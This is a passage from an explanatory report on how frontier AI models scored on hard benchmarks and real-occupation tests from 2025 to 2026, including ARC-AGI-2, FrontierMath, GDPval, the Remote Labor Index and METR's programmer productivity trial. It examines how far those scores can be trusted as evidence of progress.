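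At the 2026 IMO, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu each claimed a perfect score of 42, which only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reported that the companies received the problems only after the students had finished. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) says that the organisers officially graded both companies' solutions. The investor Deedy Das also claimed perfect scores for four other models, including ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, but AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude graded those solutions.

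Automatic graders can score proofs too high. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), two model-based graders gave Nvidia's Nemotron system about 32 points for its 2026 proofs, while the official graders gave it 30. Das's results are therefore less certain than the two official ones. But the official scores don't show how much compute the companies used, so we can't tell from them how much of the gain since 2025 came from better models.

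## Which hard tests did the best models of 2025 still fail?

When GPT-5 came out, an experimental model had just earned a gold-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad, but every publicly available model still failed most of the questions on several other tests. These included tests of unfamiliar puzzles, specialist academic knowledge, research mathematics, and algorithm design for programming contests.

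### What the tests ask

ARC-AGI-2 consists of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids in which the same unstated rule turns one grid into the other. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes one puzzle in which the solver must cut out a framed area, resize some coloured objects, and fit each into the hole of the same shape.

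The puzzles require no special knowledge. Chollet and colleagues tested candidate puzzles on 407 volunteers and found no clear link between success and occupation, mathematical background or programming skill. A successful attempt took a median of 2.2 minutes. The researchers kept only the puzzles that at least two people had solved. About a quarter of human attempts at those puzzles still failed, so a typical person would not score 100 percent on the final test.

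Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects, written by nearly a thousand experts. One question asks how many paired tendons a certain small bone in hummingbirds supports (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025). No single person could answer most of the questions. *ReThinker* (2026) reports that human experts score over 90 percent on average, but this is hard to reconcile with an audit by Phan and colleagues, which estimated that experts disagree with 15.4 percent of the answers.

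FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of original mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. Professional mathematicians wrote the 50 original Tier 4 problems, 48 of which are secret. The problems can take experts weeks to solve, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. A model can run code while it works and must submit a short program that returns the exact answer.

LiveCodeBench Pro takes its problems from programming contests. One sample problem is a game on a row of red and blue cells. Alice paints two neighbouring cells white if at least one is red, Bob does the same if at least one is blue, and whoever can't move loses. The program has to name the winner for rows of up to 500,000 cells. Checking every possible game would take far too long, but working through small cases can reveal a pattern that repeats every 34 cells, which makes the code short. Problems with a difficulty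 rating above 3,000 count as hard, and more than 99.9 percent of contestants can't solve them (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, *LiveCodeBench Pro*, 2025).

### Scores around GPT-5's release

The table's scores for GPT-5 and most of those for Gemini 2.5 Pro come from Epoch AI's GPT-5 page. On ARC-AGI-2, Grok 4's result comes from The Decoder, and the results for Claude Opus 4 and o3 come from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test. The scores on the original Tier 4 problems come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* and its article on GPT-5 Pro. A dash means these sources give no score for GPT-5.

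| Test | Version and settings | GPT-5 | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | Hidden puzzles | 10% | Grok 4 16%, Claude Opus 4 8.6%, o3 (high effort) 6.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Grok 4's score is for text-only questions | 25% | Grok 4 25% (*ReThinker*), Gemini 2.5 Pro 22% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, original set | 48 secret problems | – | GPT-5 Pro 13% (autumn 2025), Grok 4 2% (July 2025) |
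| FrontierMath Tier 4, corrected set of 2026 | Secret problems | 22% | Gemini 2.5 Pro 0% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems | Spring 2025, one attempt, no tools | – | o4-mini 0%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0% |

GPT-5 scored clearly below Grok 4 on ARC-AGI-2, but Grok 4 cost $2 to $4 per puzzle. On ARC-AGI-1, the easier first version of the test, GPT-5 nearly matched Grok 4 (65.7 percent to about 68 percent) at half the cost.

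Test settings can affect scores more than the differences between competing models do. GPT-5 scored 42 percent on Humanity's Last Exam in the University of Edinburgh's article, but 25 percent in Epoch AI's figures. Such a large gap probably comes from a different version of the model or from access to tools. On Tier 4, GPT-5 scored higher on the corrected set than the stronger GPT-5 Pro did on the original set, so scores from the two sets aren't comparable. Grok 4 scored 2 percent by solving one problem, and technical errors spoiled its attempts at eight others.

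### The argument that something was missing

These tests gave sceptics a stronger argument than the complaint that GPT-5 was a small step. If models mostly recombine patterns from their training data, they could keep improving at familiar kinds of work but remain unable to handle anything really new, and more training of the same kind wouldn't fix that.

The history of ARC-AGI-1 supports this argument. The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the test in 2019 and gave each puzzle a different rule so that memorising solutions would be useless. The best entry in a 2020 competition scored 20 percent. Developers then scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold, but by early 2024 the best score was only about 34 percent. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) says that people need about 30 seconds for one of these puzzles.

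Programming contests show a similar weakness. Zheng and colleagues compared 125 failed solutions by the reasoning model o3-mini with 125 by people of similar rating. The model made 34 more errors than the people in the logic of its algorithms, but 25 fewer in turning an algorithm into code. Most models did well on problems they could solve by combining standard techniques, and badly on those that depend on one original observation, like the colouring game. Extended reasoning also helped least with many problems of this second kind, and Zheng and colleagues asked whether the method has an inherent limit on them.

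GPT-5 scored just under 25 percent on FrontierMath in September 2025, according to *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026). When Epoch AI ran the model 32 times, the share of problems it solved at least once seemed to level off below 50 percent. Epoch AI guessed that all the models of the time, even with unlimited attempts, would together solve less than 70 percent.

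This argument is serious, and it can't be refuted by pointing to a rising average score. It fits Marcus's description of a wall, with progress on some dimensions and none on others. But only ARC-AGI-2 shows models failing at something ordinary people can do. Nearly everyone fails the hard contest problems and Tier 4, so a model that fails them may just be less able than the best human specialists.

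Results on ARC-AGI-1 also show that models can suddenly start passing a test they used to fail. In December 2024, eight months before GPT-5, a preview version of o3 scored 76 percent at an estimated $200 per puzzle, and 88 percent at about $20,000. Scaling up the older kind of model had not been enough, as sceptics had said, but developers had by then found another kind of training that worked.

### Why a low score says little about the pace

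GPT-5 scored only 10 percent on ARC-AGI-2, but that was about one and a half times the 6.5 percent that o3 had scored at high effort less than four months earlier. Chollet and colleagues consider scores below 5 percent too noisy to be meaningful, so very few earlier scores are useful for comparison.

Scores on Humanity's Last Exam started low by design. Before experts could submit a question, they had to try it on several leading models, including GPT-4o and o1. If the question had a short written answer, all the models had to get it wrong. If it was multiple-choice, one model could get it right, since it might have guessed. Contributors made over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed this check and went to human reviewers.

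Removing questions that an existing model answers correctly can create the appearance of progress. Suppose models A and B each answer 400 of 1,000 candidate questions correctly, including 300 that both get right. If the test's creators remove every question that A answers correctly, 600 remain. A scores zero on them and B scores 100 out of 600, or 17 percent, although the two models did equally well on the original 1,000.

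The scores at the exam's release may partly reflect this effect. OpenAI's o1, one of the models used in the selection, scored 8 percent. The newer o3-mini, which was not used, scored 13.4 percent on the text-only questions. Some of the difference probably reflects real improvement, but a chart that starts with GPT-4o or o1 makes early progress look faster than it was.

A test on which every model scores zero can't show any change of pace. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a problem's difficulty is the rating at which a contestant has a 50 percent chance of solving it. Under the standard Elo formula, the chance of success is

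chance = 1 / (1 + 10^((difficulty − rating)/400))

The table applies this formula to a problem with a difficulty of 3,100. Zheng and colleagues measured the two lowest ratings in early 2025. The highest rating, for Google's later Gemini 3.1 Pro, comes from LLM Stats' *LiveCodeBench Pro*.

| Model | Rating | Chance of solving the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,992 | 0.2% |
| o4-mini (high effort) | 2,116 | 0.3% |
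| Hypothetical model | 2,500 | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2,887 | 23% |

The published percentages for easy and medium problems suggest that there were 71 of each. On 71 hard problems, a model with a 3 percent chance of solving each one would still score zero about one time in nine. A model could therefore improve by almost 400 rating points, more than enough to move from the top 2.3 percent of contestants to well beyond the top 1.5 percent, without any change in its score on the hard problems.

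The 23 percent is only a rough guess at what later models can do. LLM Stats appears to confuse the test with the older LiveCodeBench, so its figure is less reliable. The hard problems may also be more difficult for models than their overall ratings imply, because so many require an original observation.

### ARC-AGI-2 after GPT-5

Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose quickly in the months after GPT-5's release. The table combines ARC Prize's mid-2025 results, Grok 4's score, and the results ARC Prize (2025) published in December.

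| System | Released | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (high effort) | April 2025 | 6.5% | $0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 8.6% | $1.93 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 16% | $2 to $4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 31% | $0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's software | December 2025 | 54% | $31 |

Higher spending doesn't explain most of this rise. Gemini 3 Pro scored nearly five times as high as o3 for about the same price, and Opus 4.5 scored more than four times as high as Opus 4 for slightly more. Spending does explain much of the jump to 54 percent. The start-up Poetiq used software that has a model write a program for each puzzle, checks the result, corrects errors and combines several runs, according to The Decoder. This added 23 points to Gemini 3 Pro's score at 38 times the cost.

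OpenAI's models made a similar jump without such software. According to OpenAI figures collected by IntuitionLabs, GPT-5.1 scored 17.6 percent and GPT-5.2 scored 52.9 percent in December.

Training on similar puzzles is a more plausible explanation than spending. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) says the foundation reports the best scores only on hidden puzzles, which prevents models from memorising the answers. But a model can still learn what ARC puzzles are like from the public ones. During one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think called the number 3 green and 6 magenta. These are the correct ARC colours, but the test gives models only numbers and never mentions ARC. ARC Prize believes companies' models are overfitting to the format, although it can't tell whether this is deliberate or how much it helps.

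GPT-5.2 Pro scored about five points higher than GPT-5 on the ECI. On ARC-AGI-1, a gain of that size should multiply the odds of a correct answer by about 2.9. If the same were true of ARC-AGI-2, GPT-5.2 Pro would have scored about 24 percent, far below the 54.2 percent that OpenAI reported. This rough comparison suggests unusually fast improvement on this kind of puzzle, though ARC-AGI-2 scores may simply be more sensitive to general ability than ARC-AGI-1 scores are.

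The Tiny Recursive Model, a specialised system with only 7 million parameters, can't hold a conversation, but it scored 8 percent on ARC-AGI-2, close to GPT-5's 10 percent. Since a system can do this well without broad intelligence, a high score is weak evidence of general reasoning, and GPT-5's low score was weak evidence that its general abilities had stopped improving.

By late November 2026, Epoch AI listed best scores of 96 percent on ARC-AGI-2 and 99 percent on ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize had already announced ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It replaces the grids with unfamiliar games that a player has to explore, partly to test whether systems can work out a goal without being told it.

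### FrontierMath and its corrections

Epoch AI said some problems in FrontierMath's Tier 4 might remain "unsolved by AI for decades", according to *AI co-mathematician* (2026). By autumn 2025, models had solved nine of the 48 secret problems at least once. In November, Gemini 3 Pro scored 19 percent, and the later GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38 percent, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. The AI co-mathematician, a system that makes many model calls, had solved 23 of the 48 by May 2026.

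These results on the original set overstate how much the models themselves improved. On 13 November 2025, Epoch AI began letting models read and write ten times as much text on each problem, because they were increasingly reaching the limit. The AI co-mathematician had no limit. In January 2026, Epoch AI found faults in two problems, one of which had caused a correct answer from GPT-5 Pro to be marked wrong.

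On the corrected set, which allows a fairer comparison, GPT-5 scored 22 percent. LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4* lists a score of 100 percent for GPT-6.1 Sol in an Epoch AI run from 29 September 2026, less than 14 months after GPT-5's release. This doesn't prove that AI has solved all 50 original problems, because the corrected set may not include them all. But it shows that the limit Epoch AI observed in GPT-5's repeated attempts did not apply to later models. Faulty problems may have caused part of that limit.

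OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 original Tier 4 problems, with solutions, but the results don't suggest that this gave its models an unfair advantage. GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems over two runs, including five of the 20 that OpenAI had never seen. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55 percent of the unseen problems and 25 percent of the others. With so few problems, chance could explain the difference, but leaked answers would have raised scores on the problems OpenAI had. GPT-5.4 Pro appears to have solved one problem by finding a 2011 paper that the problem's author didn't know about, so a correct answer may not reflect new mathematical ideas.

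### Slower progress on Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam remained difficult for much longer. Phan and colleagues thought models could plausibly exceed 50 percent by the end of 2025, but the best score listed by Epoch AI was only 55 percent in late November 2026.

The odds of a correct answer give a rough measure of the pace. They doubled about every 170 days between o3-mini in January 2025 and GPT-5 in August, then about every 250 days between GPT-5 and November 2026. If the answer key is wrong wherever experts disagree with it, the odds doubled about every 220 days in the later period, which is still slower than before.

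Of the four tests, only this one gives any evidence of a slowdown, and that evidence is weak. The earlier pace is probably overstated, because the test's creators had removed the questions that o1, a close relative of o3-mini, could answer. The later pace may be understated, because a model might have reached 55 percent well before November. Even if the slowdown is real, it began only with the release of GPT-5, so these figures can't show that progress had slowed by then.

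## How well did models do tasks from real occupations?

Most office work is easier than the questions in Humanity's Last Exam but harder to grade, because a report or slide deck has no single correct version. In two new tests in autumn 2025, people compared AI systems' work with work by professionals. On GDPval, which OpenAI published in September, graders rated the best model's work at least as good as the expert's almost half the time. On the Remote Labor Index, published in October, the best system completed only 2.5 percent of freelance projects to an acceptable standard.

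### How OpenAI built GDPval

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) named *GDPval* after gross domestic product (GDP). They chose its occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of US GDP. Within each sector, they picked up to five occupations with the highest total wages among those done mainly on a computer. This gave them 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, mechanical engineers and film editors, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year.

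Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, or 1,320 in total. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the work an expert produced in response. Other reviewers checked every task at least three times. OpenAI published five tasks per occupation, and the scores below come from this public set of 220. The professionals estimated that half of these tasks take an expert five hours or less.

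Patwardhan and colleagues reproduced one of the tasks on a conference poster. It is for a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii that lets new and prospective members stay on the property while they buy or build a home. The concierge team needs a PDF that explains how to book these stays. The PDF must include screenshots and professional branding, and its layout must work in print and on screen.

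The model receives two Word files, one with the steps and one with the screenshots. It has to match the screenshots to the steps, lay out the pages and produce a working PDF. A grader from the same occupation then sees the request, the Word files and two unlabelled PDFs, one by the model and one by a human expert. The grader decides which PDF is better or whether they are equally good. The model doesn't have to work out how the booking system operates or take the screenshots, which could be a large part of the job for a real concierge.

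Each model attempted every task three times, and three graders judged each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. A comparison took more than an hour on average.

### Wins, ties and parity

The table combines results from Patwardhan and colleagues with later ones that Brand and Burnham collected in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026).

| Model | Release | Score | What the score counts |
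|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 12.5% | "Win rate" |
| o3 | April 2025 | 35.2% | "Win rate" |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 39.0% | "Win rate" |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 47.6% | Wins and ties |
| GPT-5.2 (extra-high effort) | December 2025 | 71% | 50% wins, 21% ties |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 74% | 60% wins, 14% ties |

GPT-5's win-or-tie rate was probably between 39.0 and 47.6 percent. Patwardhan and colleagues define the win rate as how often graders rated the model's work better than the expert's, which would exclude ties, but their figures may include them. Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models they tested, so GPT-5's wins and ties together probably came to no more than Opus 4.1's 47.6 percent. If GPT-5's 39.0 percent counted only wins, it would have tied in at most 8.6 percent of comparisons, whereas GPT-5.2 tied in 21 percent.

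Ties also affect what counts as matching the experts. The poster describes a win-or-tie rate of 50 percent as parity, but a model exactly as good as the experts would win as often as it lost. If a fifth of comparisons were ties, it would win 40 percent and lose 40 percent, for a win-or-tie rate of 60 percent. Opus 4.1 was therefore further from parity than its win-or-tie rate of 47.6 percent suggests. GPT-5.2 had passed parity on these tasks, winning 50 percent of comparisons and losing 29 percent.

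Published accounts of the results differ for several reasons. Press reports such as BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans* describe GPT-5-high, which is GPT-5 run at high reasoning effort. Higher effort can raise GPT-5's score by up to 6.1 points. The October 2025 version of the paper described Opus 4.1's 47.6 percent as "just over half" of tasks, which the later conference version corrects to "just under half".

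OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) says both that performance "more than doubled" from GPT-4o to GPT-5 and that it "more than tripled". In the table, the win rate rose by a factor of 3.1 over 15 months.

### A straight line through three dates

Patwardhan and colleagues found that OpenAI's models had improved roughly linearly over time. This finding is based on only four models with three release dates, because o3 and o4-mini came out together.

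The measured pace also varied between those dates. The win rate rose 22.7 points in the 11 months from GPT-4o to o3, or about 2 points a month, and 3.8 points in the just under four months from o3 to GPT-5, or about 1 point a month. The slower period covers the months that critics were complaining about, but the difference in pace may be sampling error. With only 220 tasks, the margin of error on the difference between two models could be as large as 9 points, so the data can't rule out the 7.6-point gain that GPT-5 would have made over o3 at the earlier pace.

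Progress on this test sped up after August 2025 and far outpaced the linear trend, whichever way one counts ties. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) gives GPT-5.2 a win-or-tie rate of 70.9 percent. That is at least 23 points above the rate for GPT-5, which OpenAI had released four months earlier, so the rate rose by more than 5 points a month. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5, it rose by at most about 35 points in 15 months, or 2.4 points a month.

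GDPval's human graders recorded very fast gains, which is some evidence against the argument that models improved quickly only on work that a computer can grade. A reader of Ho's essay had predicted slower gains on benchmarks closer to economic value. Greater reasoning effort and better instructions might explain some of the improvement, though in OpenAI's experiments they added at most 6 and 5 points respectively. Other possible causes, such as training on similar tasks, are harder to measure.

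### Appearance and disagreement

Claude Opus 4.1 did best on PDFs, spreadsheets and slides, and GPT-5 did best on plain text. GPT-5 did worse on the other file types partly because it often produced ugly or broken documents. More than half of its PDFs had black squares, and 86 percent of its PowerPoint files had serious formatting errors.

OpenAI wrote new instructions telling GPT-5 to convert its pages to images and look at them before submitting. GPT-5 then did this in 97 percent of attempts, up from 15 percent. The black squares disappeared, serious errors in slides fell to 64 percent, and the win rate rose by 5 points. This helps someone who needs a slide deck, but the analysis on the slides may be no better, so a higher GDPval score doesn't necessarily mean that a model understands an occupation better.

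Brand and Burnham note that outsiders know little about how OpenAI encouraged graders to think like a paying client instead of judging by superficial qualities. Graders could also sometimes have guessed which work came from a model, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

Two graders judging the same piece of work agreed 71 percent of the time, counting a tie against a win or a loss as half agreement. That was better than chance, but not by a wide margin, since graders who picked the model at random 39 percent of the time and never called a tie would agree about 52 percent of the time. Random grading errors tend to pull scores towards 50 percent, so the real differences between weak and strong models may be larger than the measured ones.

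OpenAI also designed the test and used it on its own models. The original comparison doesn't appear to have favoured them, since a competitor's model scored highest. Outsiders have less reason to trust the later scores, because OpenAI had already shown that further training could raise the GDPval score of an experimental version of GPT-5. It also hasn't said how many people graded each piece of work in later tests.

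A smaller problem is that about 5 percent of the tasks are set at a date that has since passed. One is to write a forward-looking analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is easier for a model that can look up what happened.

### Complete instructions and severe mistakes

Occupational experts considered 89 percent of GDPval's requests well specified. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42 percent of their original length, removing hints such as where to find data in the files, GPT-5 did worse and struggled to figure out the missing context. In GDPval, a model also can't ask the client a question or revise a draft after feedback. GDPval's scores therefore don't measure how well a model can work out what a client wants, which takes up much of the time in many jobs.

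Task length also affects a model's success, as METR found for software. Win rates on GDPval were highest for tasks under two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer.

OpenAI advertised that models could do these tasks about 100 times faster and cheaper than experts, but this excludes the time people spend checking the work. An expert needs 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. If the expert tries the model once and redoes the task whenever the result isn't good enough, the expected time is

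expected time = model's time + 109 + (1 − win rate) × 404

| Model | Win rate | Model's time | Expected total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | – | – | 404 minutes |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 1 minute | 464 minutes |
| o3 | 35.2% | 3 minutes | 373 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 4 minutes | 360 minutes |

An expert would lose an hour per task by using GPT-4o but save 44 minutes by using GPT-5. A model saves time only if its win rate is above about 28 percent. Below that, it can improve a great deal and still waste time, which may be one reason people disagreed about whether progress mattered. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated these time differences, whereas METR observed programmers at work in its trial.

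The calculation also leaves out the damage severe mistakes can do. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate the GPT-5 work that had lost to a human's. These experts judged about 3 percent of it catastrophic, for example because it gave a wrong diagnosis or insulted a customer, and about 26 percent bad but not dangerous. In 23 percent of cases they disagreed with the original grader and preferred GPT-5's work. Most of the rest was usable but weaker than the human expert's.

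If GPT-5 lost 61 percent of its comparisons, slightly under 2 percent of all its work was catastrophic. By OpenAI's cost figures, trying GPT-5 first saves about $54 per task. If reviewers missed every catastrophic mistake, an average cost of about $3,000 per mistake would cancel the savings. If they caught nine out of ten, the missed mistakes would have to cost about $30,000 each on average. A rising win rate therefore doesn't by itself show that a model is safe to use in an occupation where mistakes are expensive.

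### Whole projects on the Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents, models that can use software and carry out many steps on their own, on complete freelance jobs. Researchers from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI collected 550 past projects from 358 freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, looked for more elsewhere, and kept 240 in all. Each includes a brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The projects took people a median of 11.5 hours and an average of 29, and the median price was $200.

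One project is to use photographs of a pair of earbuds to make a 3D model and five animations that show its features. This took the freelancer 60 hours. Another is to arrange "Singin' in the Rain" for particular instruments, and a third is to create images of possible interior designs for an apartment.

Graders compared the agent's work with the professional's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the agent's work was at least as good as the professional's, so it corresponds to GDPval's win-or-tie rate. Unlike in GDPval, graders used the professional's work as the reference, so the comparison was not blind.

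UNU's *Beyond the Hype* gives launch scores of 2.5 percent for the agent Manus, 2.1 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.7 percent for GPT-5. Out of 240 projects, that is six, five and four successes, so the order of the three means very little.

Mazeika and colleagues report that graders agreed more than 94 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for GDPval. High agreement is easy to reach when almost every project fails. Two graders who each passed a random 2.5 percent of projects would agree 95 percent of the time. The 94 percent figure therefore doesn't show that the graders could consistently tell which few projects deserved to pass.

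### Why the results differ so much

Remote Labor Index projects are longer than GDPval tasks, but this appears to explain only part of the gap in scores. The median length is five hours in GDPval's public set and 11.5 hours on the Remote Labor Index. METR's first curve for GPT-5 predicts a success rate of about 35 percent on five-hour software tasks and about 21 percent on 11.5-hour ones. GPT-5 scored 39 percent on GDPval and 1.7 percent on the Remote Labor Index. The comparison is rough because the tests use different standards.

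The type of work probably matters more. GDPval tasks are mostly research and writing, with results in text or office files. The Remote Labor Index consists largely of design, video, audio and 3D work, because graders had to be able to see or hear the results in a web browser. It excludes some work that models were better at, including back-end programming, because that work was hard to evaluate this way. Models were generally weaker at producing images and sound than text, and METR had found much shorter time horizons for operating software on a screen.

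A freelance project also tends to have several parts, and a client may reject all of them if one is unusable. If an agent had a 50 percent chance of getting each part of the earbud project right, and its successes were independent, it would produce a good 3D model and five good animations only once in 64 attempts on average. GDPval tasks usually require a single file, so a model can get credit for doing part of a job even if it can't finish the whole job. Mazeika and colleagues therefore interpret GDPval as evidence that AI can help professionals, and their own test as a measure of whether AI can replace them on a project.

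Poor tools and a short time limit may also have lowered the scores. According to Brand and Burnham, the first agents had only an hour per project and lacked much of the relevant software. Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 don't run on the Linux computers that some agents used, so these agents had to use less capable alternatives. But after the researchers installed more software and gave the agents much more time, Claude Opus 4.5 still completed only 4 percent of projects.

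Both tests give the model all the necessary information at the start, so neither includes the uncertainty of ordinary work. Brand and Burnham compared them with APEX-Agents, a test by the company Mercor that hides the relevant files among unrelated ones. Its 480 tasks come from investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and take people about two hours on average. Claude Opus 4.6 had the top score in February 2026, at 30 percent, less than half of GPT-5.2 Pro's score on GDPval, whose tasks are much longer. The scores aren't directly comparable, because Mercor deliberately made its tasks hard for models and an AI grades the answers against a list of facts. But the result is further evidence that GDPval's high scores depend partly on the lack of uncertainty in its tasks.

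### Scores in 2026

The Remote Labor Index had no earlier results to compare with its first scores, so it can't show whether progress slowed in the summer of 2025. The automation rate was also too close to zero to measure the pace of progress. But graders compared different agents' work, which can reveal progress even when a client would reject all of it, and Mazeika and colleagues reported steady improvement.

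The next table combines the launch score, Brand and Burnham's figure for Opus 4.5, and results from The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*.

| System | Results published | Automation rate | Setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | Manus's own agent |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | By February 2026 | 4% | More software and a longer time limit |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | By February 2026 | 4.17% | Claude Cowork |
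| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% | Stronger scaffolding |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% | Stronger scaffolding |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 16.1% | Stronger scaffolding |

The increase from 2.5 to about 4 percent represents only about four more projects, which could easily be chance. The later increase, more than sixfold in about nine months, is too large to be chance. The newsletter Import AI (2026) calls it a significant improvement.

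The increase came from both better models and better scaffolding. Human Progress' *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* quotes the Center for AI Safety, which said it had paired the new models with "stronger agent scaffolding". However, Fable 5 scored almost twice as high as Opus 4.8 in the same round of tests, so the scaffolding probably doesn't explain the whole increase. Scores have risen since 2025, but Fable 5 still failed more than four out of five projects.

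GDPval had the opposite problem by 2026, because the best models were approaching its maximum score. In February, GPT-5.2 Pro had the top official score, 74 percent. Artificial Analysis runs its own version, GDPval-AA, on the public tasks, using the same scaffold for every model. Google's Gemini 3 Pro acts as the judge, comparing each model's work with other models' work instead of an expert's. Brand and Burnham report that Opus 4.6 clearly beat GPT-5.2 on GDPval-AA. In June, an archived Artificial Analysis leaderboard showed Opus 4.8 in first place with 1890 points. These relative scores can't be converted into a win-or-tie rate, so they can't extend OpenAI's series.

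A much larger study supports the view that progress on office tasks was broad. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers on over 6,000 tasks based on a US government database of occupations. They found that AI mostly improved gradually at many kinds of tasks, rather than suddenly mastering narrow groups of them. But they included only text tasks that a language model could plausibly do, so their result is little evidence of progress on the design, audio and video projects that agents did badly on in 2025.

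## Did programmers get more done with better models?

OpenAI calculated from its GDPval results that experts would save time by letting GPT-5 try their tasks first. METR had already measured AI's effect on working time directly, in an experiment with programmers published in July 2025, and found that AI made them slower. The experiment took place while the time horizons METR measured were growing quickly.

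### Experienced developers in their own projects

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

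Each developer listed real project tasks, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI for each task. Because developers listed the tasks first, they couldn't choose different work for the two conditions. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and most chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without it, averaging two hours each.

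| | Change in time per task with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

Simply comparing the average times gives a slowdown of 34 percent, but the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder. Becker and colleagues therefore fitted the equation

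ln(time) = α + β × AI + δ × ln(forecast time without AI)

where AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 otherwise. The effect on time is exp(β) − 1, so a β of about 0.17 means 19 percent longer.

METR (2026) later reported a confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent longer. One alternative method that accounts for the choice of developers as well as tasks gave a somewhat wider interval, so the data may not quite rule out a zero effect. They do rule out the 20 percent time saving the developers thought they had made, which is far from even the low end of the interval.

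That mistake weakens all evidence that relies on programmers' reports of their own speed. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that the slowdown was plausible for the tasks and models of early 2025. The developer felt faster with newer tools, but accepted that the trial was a reason to be less confident in that feeling.

### Working code that was not ready to use

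Five days after GPT-5's release, METR's *Research Update* (2025) reported on an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet that attempted 18 of the trial's tasks on its own. The tasks came from two of the projects and had taken their maintainers 1.3 hours on average. The agent never saw the tests that the human authors had written for their own solutions, and its code passed all of them in 38 percent of attempts, give or take 19 percentage points.

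METR's researchers then read 15 of the agent's solutions and judged that all of them needed further work before a maintainer could merge them into the project's shared code.

| Fault | 11 solutions that failed the tests | 4 solutions that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 1 of 4 |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 4 of 4 |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 3 of 4 |
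| Errors in formatting or types | 73% | 3 of 4 |
| Other problems, such as wordy or fragile code | 64% | 2 of 4 |

Every solution had at least three of these faults. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to finish the four that passed, and 42 minutes across all 15. Writing the code from scratch had taken 78 minutes, so the agent's draft should have saved time, which is hard to reconcile with the trial. But METR calls the estimates very rough, and they cover only the repairs, not the time a developer spends writing prompts and deciding whether to keep a draft.

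METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found the same problem in a larger study of five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 solutions by these models without being told who or what had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed SWE-bench Verified's automatic tests.

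METR adjusted that figure for the reviewers' inconsistency. They accepted only 68 percent of a sample of human-written solutions that their projects had already merged, so METR counts 68 percent as a perfect score. The models also had one attempt and no feedback, whereas people usually revise their code after a review. METR therefore doesn't treat the result as a fundamental limit on what the models can do.

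### Why longer horizons did not save time

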